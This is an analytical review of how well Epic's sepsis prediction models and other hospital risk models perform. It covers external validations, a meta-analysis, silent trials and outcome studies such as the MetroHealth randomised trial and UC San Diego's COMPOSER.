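Harris Health, the public health system of Houston's county, switched on version 1 in December 2022 with an alert threshold of 6. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers all 145,885 adult encounters at Harris Health's two emergency departments in 2023. It uses the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of infection (here, orders for a blood culture and antibiotics) and a rise of at least two points in an organ dysfunction score. By this definition, 5,433 encounters (3.7%) involved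 sepsis.

The results depend heavily on whether an alert must come before the sepsis to count as correct. If any alert during the stay counts, the model flagged 2,253 of the 5,433 cases, a sensitivity of 41%, and 31% of its alerts were correct, compared with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 12% at Michigan. But in half of the flagged cases the patient already had sepsis when the alert came, and the median warning time was zero minutes. When Ostermayer and colleagues counted only sepsis that began within six hours after an alert, 550 alerts were correct and the PPV fell to 7.6%.

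The paper reports a sensitivity of 14.7% for this six-hour window, which is too high because the calculation leaves out 1,703 patients who had sepsis and an alert outside the window. With these patients included, the model gave timely warning in 550 of 5,433 cases, or 10%. Elsewhere the paper states that 1,126 patients had an alert in the six hours before sepsis, which is inconsistent with the 550 and would still be only 21% of cases.

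The Houston test is hard to compare with Michigan's for two reasons. The alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart, so a late alert could mean that the score rose late or that nobody had looked. This makes the model look worse than its scores would. The alerts were also live, so some may have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that made the patient count as a sepsis case, which makes the model look better.

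Ostermayer and colleagues also simulated a random alert, and its specificity and negative predictive value were similar to the model's. Any alert that fires rarely will do well on both measures when the condition is rare. Only 0.4% of the random alerts were correct, so the model was still far better than chance. But it was of little use to doctors, because they had usually begun to act by the time they saw its alert.

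The researchers suspect that the model was less accurate because their patients, most of whom were Hispanic or Black, differed from those Epic used to build it. This remains a guess, because they report sepsis rates by race but not the alert's accuracy by race.

### The Northwell meta-analysis

Patel and colleagues, who work at Northwell Health in New York, combined the published tests of Epic's prediction tools. They searched for papers from January 2018 to August 2025 and found 22 studies that met their criteria, covering more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. For each tool with at least two studies, they calculated a pooled AUROC, an average that allows for real differences between sites:

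| Epic tool | Results pooled | Pooled AUROC | Lowest and highest result | Epic's own AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 15 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis Model, version 1 | 11 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 7 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 | 0.73 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Patient no-show | 2 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 | 0.77 |

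The pooled result was below Epic's figure for all five tools, and Patel and colleagues conclude that Epic's figures appear to overestimate real-world performance. The gaps vary too much to support a single judgment of Epic. The gap was 0.01 for the Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, and 0.03 for readmissions. The lowest readmission result came from 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics at home, an unusual population for a general readmission score.

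The gap for the End-of-Life Care Index is larger, but two of its three studies included only cancer patients, who are harder to rank by risk because their risk of dying is already high. In the third study, of about 216,000 older adults, the AUROC was 0.82, closer to Epic's figure of 0.89 but still clearly lower. The no-show model is harder to defend because its AUROC was 0.58 among about 92,000 primary care patients, compared with Epic's figure of 0.77.

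The pooled figure of 0.65 for sepsis adds less evidence against version 1 than one might expect from the number of patients. Nine of the eleven results come from the nine hospitals in Lyons's study, and the other two come from the Michigan studies. The second Michigan study covers the whole period of the first, so the pooled analysis probably counts many hospitalisations twice. Patel and colleagues left out the Houston study because they excluded papers that did not report an AUROC.

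Some more favourable results are also missing. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues, which found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, the top of Epic's range. The study identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, which are similar to the billing codes Epic had used. This result fits Singh's view that the choice of label explains part of the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's, although one study from another hospital can't prove it.

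Patel and colleagues also calculated I², the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than chance. It was at least 93% for every tool and 99.7% for the sepsis model. With tens of thousands of encounters per hospital, chance plays almost no part, so even small differences would push I² close to 100%. The AUROC range, from 0.54 to 0.72, is more informative for a hospital deciding whether to use the model. A rough calculation from the eleven results suggests that the next hospital could get an AUROC anywhere from about 0.5, which is no better than chance, to about 0.8, which is what Epic reported.

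Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. A spokesperson told the trade publication TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that the current sepsis model can be adapted to each site, that independent researchers had validated it at four health systems, and that Epic advises customers to validate and customise its models. The point about older models is correct, at least for sepsis, but according to Epic, more than 100 organisations still used version 1 in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2.

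### Version 2 at four health systems

Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, who worked on the 2021 Michigan study, also co-wrote the study that Epic's spokesperson cited. Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. The encounters came from one large referral hospital each at Michigan and OHSU, six academic and community hospitals at Emory, and a large safety-net hospital at MetroHealth, which treats many poor or uninsured patients.

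All four systems had been using version 1 for their sepsis alerts. When they switched the alerts to version 2, they kept version 1 running silently in the background, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. They used the Sepsis-3 definition and ignored all scores from after a patient met it. To compare the sites fairly, they found the threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

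| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
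| Median warning before sepsis, for flagged cases | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and at every threshold. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a PPV between 7% and 14%. The 0.84 is slightly above the range that Epic had reported for version 1. One likely reason for the high figure is that this study included emergency patients who went home, whereas the Michigan study of 2021 included only hospitalisations.

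Version 2 also relies much less on clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, depending on the site. In the second Michigan study, a similar restriction had cut version 1's AUROC by 0.15, to below chance. In the cases that version 2 flagged correctly, the median time from the alert to the clinician's first such order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

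A long warning time does not always make an alert useful, however. At OHSU, a quarter of the correct alerts came more than 81 hours before sepsis began. Some of those patients may have had slowly developing infections, but others were probably well enough when the alert came and fell ill later for unrelated reasons. An analysis that counts each hospital stay once treats both kinds of alert as correct.

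More alerts count as false when sepsis must occur within a shorter time. If staff responded to every alert, they would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to find one case of sepsis within the next 12 hours, and 24 to 69 to find one within four hours. Wong and colleagues calculated that muting repeat alerts for eight hours would substantially reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false.

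### Why one threshold can't serve all four sites

At Michigan, 60% of the patients who developed sepsis reached a score of 14 or higher beforehand. At Emory, the same share reached 37 or higher. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would also have missed every sepsis patient whose highest score beforehand was between 14 and 36. Emory would have caught more than 60% of its cases with Michigan's threshold, but with more false alerts than it needed to catch 60%.

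Part of the difference arises because all four sites tuned version 2 on their own past patients before switching it on, which changed the model's internal parameters. Dutta and colleagues report that at Mass General Brigham, Epic fixed the type of model, its inputs and the settings that control training, and the hospital system then trained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters. Two hospitals that both run "version 2" are therefore running related but different models, and there is no reason to expect a score of 30 to mean the same thing in both.

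Version 2 was most accurate at Emory and MetroHealth, where sepsis usually began in the emergency department, and less accurate at the two referral hospitals, where more cases began later in the stay. Wong and colleagues think that sepsis acquired in hospital is harder to predict because those patients are already ill with something else. Lyons and colleagues suggested the same for version 1. Length of stay may also have contributed. A typical Michigan patient received 93 scores, compared with 11 at MetroHealth, so Michigan patients without sepsis had many more chances to reach a high score.

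Choosing a threshold for each site makes the sensitivities equal, but the share of encounters flagged still differs widely. Based on the published rates, catching 60% of cases would mean flagging about 19% of all encounters at Michigan, 15% at OHSU, 8% at Emory and 5% at MetroHealth. A team of nurses that could handle the alerts at MetroHealth might be overwhelmed at Michigan, even if the two hospitals were the same size, so Michigan could reasonably decide to catch fewer cases.

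The AUROCs are a poor guide to these decisions. MetroHealth had a higher AUROC than OHSU (0.92 vs. 0.85) but a lower PPV (20% vs. 26%), because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

### Patients without a usable score

The 60% sensitivity excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour of a visit, before the laboratory had returned a complete blood count. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that period because they are unreliable, so these patients had no usable version 2 score, and Wong and colleagues left them out. They made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory, 15% at OHSU, 20% at MetroHealth and 30% at Michigan.

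If these patients count as missed, the model catches about 54% of all sepsis cases at Emory, 51% at OHSU, 48% at MetroHealth and 42% at Michigan at the thresholds in the table. Missing them probably does not seriously harm these patients, because people who meet sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving are often visibly ill, and no model could have given much warning. But a hospital cannot rely on the alert to cover everyone in the waiting room. The share of cases missed this way depends on how quickly the hospital's staff draw and process blood, so Epic could not know it for a particular hospital.

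### How well Epic's figures for version 2 held up

Epic had reported AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.86 for version 2 at three sites. The AUROC was higher than that at Emory and MetroHealth, within the range at OHSU and 0.01 below it at Michigan. Dutta and colleagues quote a slightly different range from Epic, 0.84 to 0.88, along with a PPV of 14% to 20% at a sensitivity of 60%. At their own hospitals, the model had an AUROC of 0.89 and a PPV of 20%. These results show that vendors do not always overstate their models' performance.

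As in Houston, live alerts may have helped create some of the cases they appeared to predict. In the four-system study, this would have inflated the measured performance of version 2 but not version 1, whose scores were hidden. But sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, and the Mass General Brigham result came from a silent trial, where alerts could not have had this effect. Leaving aside I² and the pooled averages, the results from all four systems and the separate silent trial were close to the vendor's numbers, which is fairly strong evidence for those numbers.

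The four-system study can't show how version 2 performs without tuning, because every site tuned it first. Tuttle and colleagues found a patient-level AUROC of 0.86 for the untuned version at Tufts, which suggests that the basic model is sound. But these results don't show how much tuning would have improved performance at Tufts, or how much the four systems would have lost without it. Measuring that directly would require running the model with and without tuning on the same patients.

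Tuning also takes data that some hospitals don't have. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters, according to Patel and colleagues. Mass General Brigham sees that many in about three weeks, but its two critical access hospitals, which are small rural hospitals, had 11,215 encounters between them in five and a half months. At that rate, one such hospital alone would need almost three years to reach 35,000. Small hospitals outside a large network may therefore have to use the untuned model, for which there is less evidence.

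Epic's accuracy figures for version 2 were also no easier for outsiders to check than those for version 1. Wong and colleagues cite a February 2025 Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source for Epic's range of 0.83 to 0.86. The figures were about right, but outsiders could confirm this only by testing the model themselves.

### Accuracy and benefit to patients

Studies of this kind can measure how accurate a model is and how much its accuracy varies between hospitals, but not whether using it helps patients. Wong and colleagues say their study was not designed to measure effects on outcomes such as mortality.

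These studies also miss untreated sepsis, because Sepsis-3, as these researchers applied it, counts only patients who received a culture and antibiotics. A patient with untreated sepsis is classified as not having it, and an alert for her counts as false, even though she is the kind of patient an early warning should help. Modern hospitals probably have few such patients, but none of these studies could count them.

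*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined both accuracy and care in two emergency departments of a large children's health system between January 2021 and April 2024. When a child's score crossed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse, and clinicians then met briefly (a "sepsis huddle") to decide what to do. Taking into account the threshold and the timing of alerts in practice, the researchers found that the model's accuracy was substantially lower than the vendor's figures. They attribute the difference to local workflows, documentation habits and patients.

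Sepsis was very rare in these departments, with 1,114 cases in 331,061 visits (0.34%) after the alert went live. At that rate, even a hypothetical model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have a PPV of only about 6%.

Care nevertheless became somewhat faster. The average time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and children received their first large dose of fluids about 17 minutes sooner. Before the alert, 45 of 741 children with sepsis died within 30 days, compared with 52 of 1,114 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the model's effect from that of the huddles or anything else that changed over those three years. The share of visits with a sepsis diagnosis rose as well, and if staff had started to recognise milder cases, the death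 rate would have fallen even without better treatment.

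## Silent trials of prediction models

The four-system study of version 2 began after the hospitals had switched on the new alerts, whereas a hospital gets the results of a silent trial before anyone relies on the tool.

### From pass mark to decision

The hospital first writes down the label, threshold and pass mark that define success. A sepsis alert might pass if it flags at least half of all cases before the first antibiotic order and raises no more than ten false alerts for each true one. At Duke, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*, clinical experts help define the outcome measures, and the team sets targets relative to standard practice before it develops a model. The measures include the number of alerts per shift and the time needed to evaluate each one. Duke then tests the model on old records, and only models that pass go on to a silent run.

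Engineers next connect the tool to the live record but hide its output from clinicians. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes how Stanford Health Care does this. The model runs on a timer or when a clinician takes an action such as signing a laboratory order. The software fetches the patient's current data, calculates a prediction and stores it with the time, the patient's identifier and the inputs. A second program later looks up the patient's outcome and attaches it to the stored prediction. Engineers can use the stored inputs to find out why a prediction was wrong.

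Once enough outcomes have accumulated, evaluators compare the results with the pass mark. The committee can then switch the tool on, have it fixed and retested, or drop it. A hospital can also use the trial to choose a threshold, but it then needs to test that threshold on a later group of patients. Otherwise, the performance it reports is the best result from the same data it used to choose the threshold.

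### Why the output stays hidden

Live alerts can prevent some of the cases they predict and help create others, which distorts any later test of the model. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that preventing cases makes a model look worse the more it helps. A silent trial avoids both problems by hiding the model's output, so the model can't influence treatment. But the label still depends on what clinicians do, so a silent trial can miss untreated sepsis, just as other tests can.

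### What live data reveal

Old records can flatter a model because they include data that arrived too late for live use. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured how much this matters at Michigan, using a model that predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea in hospital patients. They ran it silently for almost a year and afterwards pulled the same patients' data from the hospital's research database:

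| Patients admitted | Source of data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to June 2020 | Research database | 0.778 |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | Research database | 0.783 |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | Live records | 0.767 |

The AUROC drops by 0.011 in total from the first row to the last. The passage of time contributed −0.005, since the model did slightly better on the later patients, and the switch to live data contributed 0.016. All of these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. But the PPV fell from 3.6% to 2.6%, which means about 37 false alerts for each true one instead of 27. With fewer than 200 infections a year, some of this change may be due to chance too, but nurses would notice it, even though it barely affects the AUROC.

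The silent run also revealed problems in the live data. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 20% differed between the live data and the research database on more than 1% of patient-days. When the researchers replaced the live medication histories with those from the research database, the AUROC for the first half of the study rose from 0.769 to 0.787, so the live medication feed was an obvious candidate for repair. The software also produced no scores on 10 of the 356 days, a kind of failure that does not occur in a retrospective test.

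Corbin and colleagues found larger drops at Stanford. They silently ran 12 models that predict whether a laboratory result will be abnormal, and all 12 had a lower AUROC than in the retrospective test, by 0.01 to 0.08 and about 0.05 on average. Some data that had appeared to be available at the time of the order was not, and some inputs did not map cleanly from the research database to the live record. The retrospective data also ended in 2021, over a year before the silent run, so changes in patients or practice may have contributed.

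Careful preparation doesn't always prevent this. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, which built on Stanford's system, reports that inputs still differed in live use after careful mapping. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* reports unexpectedly large amounts of missing data for key variables when a model for leukaemia patients was deployed in Denmark.

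A change in how clerks fill in a form can affect a model's performance. *From prediction to practice* describes a 13-month silent test of a model that predicts missed MRI appointments, in which the AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61. The model's most predictive input was whether the reason for the appointment read "None Given". About 13% to 15% of appointments had that entry in 2015 to 2019, and the share later fell to 5% or 6%.

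### Two tools that silent trials changed

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues built a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants' swollen kidneys will need surgery. *The silent trial* (2022) reports their test of it at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on held-back images from the original dataset but 0.50, no better than chance, on 523 kidneys in the silent trial. At the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

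The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had an obstructed right kidney. Adding age and kidney side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was a difference in the image files. The original images were processed JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs, some of them unprocessed. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before feeding them to the model, the AUROC rose to about 0.85.

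That repair used the same patients in whom the fault had appeared, so the team retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 new kidneys. The AUROC was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on whether the model included age and kidney side. If the hospital had started using the model in care after the first test, doctors would have seen a warning for every child.

St. Michael's Hospital, also in Toronto, had smaller problems with CHARTwatch, which predicts death or transfer to intensive care. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent phase that began in November 2019. During this phase, the hospital replaced its test for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage, and the team had to rescale the results. The team also dropped medications and nurses' notes as inputs because database connections were unreliable, which did not reduce accuracy.

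The team chose a threshold meant to give a PPV of 40%, but in the silent phase the PPV was 31%, or a little over two false alerts per true one. Clinicians had asked for about two, so going ahead was reasonable. After launch, the PPV was 27% and the AUROC was 0.76, compared with 31% and 0.79 in the silent phase. The silent-phase results were therefore a fairly good forecast of performance after launch, and for PPV a better one than the original target.

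### One silent run at Tufts, three verdicts

The Tufts results for the untuned ESM v2 came from a silent run at three hospitals between 16 August and 31 October 2024. Tuttle and colleagues analysed the stored scores for 31,951 hospitalisations, including emergency visits, of which 1,049 involved sepsis. They kept the threshold at 25 and varied only the counting method.

The patient-level analysis used each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. The prediction-level analysis took the highest score of the previous two hours at each hourly check and compared it with whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. A second version of the prediction-level analysis muted alerts for eight hours after each alert.

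| Analysis | AUROC | PPV | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Per prediction | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |
| Per prediction, repeat alerts muted | 0.53 | Not reported | Not reported |

A committee that required an AUROC of at least 0.80 would approve the model based on the first row and reject it based on the second. A committee that accepted up to ten false alerts per true one would make the same decisions.

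The false-alert counts differ mainly because a patient can be flagged wrongly many times. If a patient without sepsis has a score above 25 for twelve hours, the patient-level analysis counts one false alert and the prediction-level analysis counts about twelve. Alerts that came more than eight hours before sepsis began also count as false in the prediction-level analysis but are ignored in the patient-level analysis.

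Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level AUROC is biased upwards. The score for each case is selected using the time sepsis occurred, and the calculation compares an eight-hour window for patients with sepsis with the whole stay for everyone else. They conclude that the sensitivity and specificity make sense separately, but that the AUROC built from them doesn't correspond to any decision a clinician faces. This is a good argument against using 0.86 as a pass mark.

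Two features of the study may have lowered the AUROC of 0.62. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so the later checks compare patients who were ill enough to stay and are harder to tell apart. The researchers also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour and averaged them. This average doesn't reflect whether the model gave higher scores early in the stay, although 72% of the sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours. At Mass General Brigham, the tuned model had a prediction-level AUROC of 0.84 over the same eight-hour horizon. Tuning and averaging may each explain part of the difference, but nobody has measured their effects separately.

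The 24 false alerts are harder to dismiss, because the four-system study found a similar burden with tuned models. They matter less to a hospital that plans to add each flagged patient to a watchlist only once, because the first row better reflects what its staff would experience.

The result for muted alerts needs the most caution. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that early false alerts silence later ones that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis, which is a real risk. But an AUROC of 0.53 doesn't show that muted alerts are useless to staff. If an alert appears at 10:00, the software mutes repeats until 18:00, and sepsis begins at 17:00, an analysis that treats the muted hours as unflagged will count misses in the afternoon, even though staff received a warning seven hours before onset. A committee would learn more from the share of patients who had at least one visible alert in time,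 and from the number of alerts each shift received.

Based on the published rates, the model flagged about 4,480 stays in 77 days, or 58 a day across the three hospitals, and about eight of those 58 alerts were correct. Patients over 69 made up a quarter of all stays but about 60% of the false alerts, because specificity was only 68% in that age group. For patients under 34, specificity was 99%, but the model caught only 35% of cases. A ward for older patients would therefore get many more false alerts per patient than the hospital as a whole, and a committee might want a separate pass mark for it.

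Among the patients the model flagged, the median warning time was two hours. The study excluded 119 stays in which the first score arrived only when sepsis began. Counting these stays as missed would lower the sensitivity from 62% to about 56%. A hospital has good reason to count them, because those patients would have had no warning.

### How often hospitals publish silent trials

Published silent trials are rare. The scoping review mentioned earlier found 75 across medicine between 2015 and 2025, whereas Corbin and colleagues put the number of studies on risk models alone at more than 250,000. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, an October 2026 editorial, notes that most articles in its collection had not reached silent testing or a prospective trial.

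Silent testing is more common among groups that put a model into use. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers models that predict deterioration in hospitalised adults, found that 71% of groups reported a silent or prospective evaluation. The silent phases lasted from two weeks to ten months and averaged 4.4 months. Hospitals probably also run many silent tests as routine quality checks and never write them up. Tests that end with a rejected tool may be the least likely to be published, which would make tools look better in the published record than they are.

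The reports are also hard to compare. The same review found a wide range of measures, even within single groups, and only two groups used the same measures to report accuracy before and after launch. For the other groups, a reader can't tell whether the silent results predicted performance after launch. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* likewise describes evidence from this stage as "conceptually unsettled".

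Kwong and colleagues recommend assessing not only accuracy but also whether the tool works equally well for different groups of patients, how long it takes staff to use, and what patients and clinicians think of it. They timed their own software (under a minute per prediction) and gave families a questionnaire. A test that only stores scores in the background can measure differences between groups, but not how long the tool takes to use or what people think of it.

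### How long a hospital has to wait

The length of a silent trial depends mostly on how quickly cases accumulate. Resampling studies such as *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) produced the older rule of thumb of at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a suggestion of more than 250 to detect small but important differences.

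Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, argue that no fixed sample size suits every model. They recommend deciding how precisely to estimate each performance measure, calculating the sample size each requires and using the largest. Their example is a model that predicts deterioration in COVID-19 patients, 43% of whom deteriorate. Estimating the AUROC to within about 0.05 requires 347 patients, including 149 who deteriorate. Checking calibration properly requires 949, including 408 who deteriorate.

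Those totals don't transfer to sepsis, which is much rarer. The calibration requirement also applies to the ESM only if the hospital first converts its scores into risks. For an alert, the precision of the sensitivity estimate is a more natural place to start. Its approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[s(1 − s) ÷ n]

where s is the sensitivity and n the number of sepsis cases. If sepsis occurs in 3% of encounters and the true sensitivity is 60%, the waiting times are:

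| Sepsis cases | Likely range of measured sensitivity | Encounters needed | Wait at 1,000 encounters a month | Wait at 5,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% to 70% | 3,333 | 3.3 months | 20 days |
| 200 | 53% to 67% | 6,667 | 6.7 months | 40 days |
| 400 | 55% to 65% | 13,333 | 13.3 months | 2.7 months |

The hospital must also wait for the last patients' outcomes. With 100 sepsis cases, it could distinguish a model that catches 60% of them from one that catches 33%, as version 1 did in the first Michigan study, but not from one that catches 55%. That is probably good enough for most approval decisions, so a small hospital can get a useful answer in three or four months. A precise answer would take a year.

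Collecting enough cases to test a model on a subgroup takes far longer than collecting enough overall. At Tufts, patients under 34 accounted for 5% of sepsis cases. A hospital with 30 cases a month and the same age mix would need more than five years to collect 100 cases in that group, so small hospitals will have to rely on larger ones for evidence about subgroups.

A large health system has reason to keep a silent trial running after it has enough cases. Tufts would have reached 100 cases in about a week, which is too short to reveal seasonal changes, the effect of a new laboratory test or a failing data feed. At Michigan, the feed problem lasted from mid-December to February.

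### What a silent trial leaves open

A silent trial doesn't show how staff will respond to alerts, and it can't rule out harm from an accurate model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses models that harm patients even though they stay accurate after launch. For example, if a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors respond by withholding a treatment that would have saved her, her death makes the prediction correct.

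Waiting may also harm patients. At Tufts, the software flagged 650 patients before sepsis began, and nobody saw those warnings. The trial could not measure how many of them would have been treated sooner if the warnings had been seen, since clinicians may already have been acting. The case for a short silent trial is stronger when other hospitals have already shown that the tool improves care.

Computing for a silent trial is cheap. Corbin and colleagues spent less than $300 on cloud services to run 12 models for five weeks. Staff cost more, because the researchers' system needs engineers, data scientists, network security specialists and people who know the record software. If the record vendor supplies the model, there is less to build, but someone still has to check the model's inputs, define the label and analyse the results.

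Silent testing is harder in hospitals that already rely on an alert. Wong and colleagues considered silent testing of both versions the ideal design but could not do it, because their sites depended on the models for clinical care. Such a hospital can keep the old alert live and run its replacement silently, but the old alert may then influence who counts as a case, which can bias the comparison. Randomly withholding the live alert from some patients would remove that influence, but *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* warns that this may put patients at risk once the tool is part of standard care. It is ethically easier to run the test before anyone depends on the alert.

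## What studies after go-live found about sepsis alerts

An accurate alert helps a patient only if it comes before treatment, someone acts on it, and acting sooner changes the outcome. Suppose 1,000 patients at a hypothetical hospital develop sepsis, and faster antibiotics save two of every 100 patients who get them. This benefit is roughly the difference in mortality between timely and delayed treatment in Conlon and colleagues' Michigan data.

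| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged before treatment | 300 | 600 |
| Share of those whom staff treat sooner | 80% | 20% |
| Patients treated sooner | 240 | 120 |
| Deaths avoided | About 5 | About 2 |

Model B identifies twice as many patients in time as Model A, but using it saves half as many. Accuracy tests measure only the first row. To measure the other rows, researchers have to compare patients whose clinicians saw the alert with similar patients whose clinicians didn't.

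### The MetroHealth trial

The best evidence of this kind on version 1 of the ESM comes from MetroHealth in Cleveland, which later took part in the four-system study of version 2. *Surviving sepsis, with help from an EHR-integrated early warning system* (Tarabichi, 2021) reports that the hospital prepared by first running the model silently in its emergency department for nine months, with a threshold of 5. The model would have flagged 1,644 visits, with an average of fewer than 12 alerts a day.

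Among MetroHealth patients with a suspected infection, the silent alerts caught 89.5% of those who later died or spent three days in intensive care, and 27% of the alerts were correct. Predicting which of these patients would do badly is easier than detecting sepsis among all hospitalised adults, as the Michigan study tried to do. The results are therefore not directly comparable with Michigan's much lower sensitivity of 33% and PPV of 12%. Only 53.6% of the MetroHealth alerts came before antibiotics, so nearly half could not have sped up the first dose.

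The team still didn't know whether the alert would help, so they ran a randomised trial from August to December 2019. They assigned patients to two groups by the last digit of their internal ID numbers. For half the patients, an alert put a flag on the department's track board and notified a pharmacist. The flag showed no score because the team wanted staff to treat it as a yes or no. For the other half, the software recorded the alert but hid it.

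*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the main results for 598 patients, and Tarabichi's talk adds the separate outcomes. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the alert had no effect.

| Outcome | Alert hidden (313 patients) | Alert shown (285 patients) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 0.039 |
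| Median days alive and out of hospital, out of 28 | 22.5 | 24.1 | 0.011 |
| Median length of stay | 4.0 days | 3.2 days | 0.12 |
| Died within 28 days | 9.9% | 6.0% | 0.077 |
| Returned to hospital within 28 days | 30.7% | 24.6% | 0.096 |

The result for antibiotics is fairly convincing. Patients got them about 42 minutes sooner, and staff did not give antibiotics or fluids to more patients overall. The difference was 54 minutes in the subgroup whose score came first, where an alert should matter most.

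Pharmacists probably contributed a good deal to the faster treatment. The median time from alert to antibiotic order fell from 1.4 to 0.6 hours. The time from order to first dose also fell, from 0.7 to 0.4 hours, and a risk score can't speed up drug preparation. The trial doesn't show how much the pharmacists would have achieved without the score, because each patient's staff got either both parts of the intervention or neither.

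The evidence on deaths is weaker. At MetroHealth, the 28-day death rate was 3.9 percentage points lower with the alert, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 8 points lower to slightly higher. A trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group to reliably detect a fall in the death rate from 10% to 8%, roughly ten times as many as MetroHealth had.

The gain of 1.6 days alive and out of hospital has stronger statistical support, but it is surprisingly large for antibiotics given 42 minutes sooner. Tarabichi reports a correlation of −0.18 between the two measures, so time to antibiotics accounted for only about 3% of the variation in days. The flag may have improved care in other ways, or chance may have enlarged the difference. Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, said the trial ended early because the workflow was so effective (Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing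 discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*). Trials that stop early because of good results tend to overestimate the benefit.

Tarabichi thinks his results differ from Michigan's mainly because he tested the alert together with the clinicians who used it. In MetroHealth's announcement, he said recent studies had assessed how the score "worked in isolation". This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes an AUROC of 0.63 as proof that the alert can't help. But the trial doesn't show that version 1 was good at early detection.

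The two sets of findings are consistent if the alert worked partly by prompting staff to act faster. A score that rises after a doctor orders tests doesn't help that doctor recognize sepsis, but it may still prompt a pharmacist to get the antibiotics ready. If so, MetroHealth's benefit may depend on having a pharmacist available to respond, and a hospital that installs only the alert shouldn't expect the same result.

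### COMPOSER at UC San Diego

COMPOSER is a deep-learning sepsis model that UC San Diego Health developed and connected to its Epic records. It is designed to reduce false alarms by labelling a patient "indeterminate" when the patient's data differ too much from its training data. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments in the 705 days before the alert went live with 1,152 in the 145 days afterwards.

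The alert went to nurses because emergency physicians may have 15 to 20 patients and might not have the right chart open. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month on average. Nurses chose "Will Notify MD Immediately" in over half of their responses, and only about 6% of alerts got no response.

The main result is a fall of 1.9 percentage points in hospital mortality, or 22 additional survivors. This compares the 9.5% death rate with COMPOSER to the 11.4% that a statistical model estimated without it, based on earlier trends and patients' characteristics. The actual death rate fell by less, from 10.3% to 9.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

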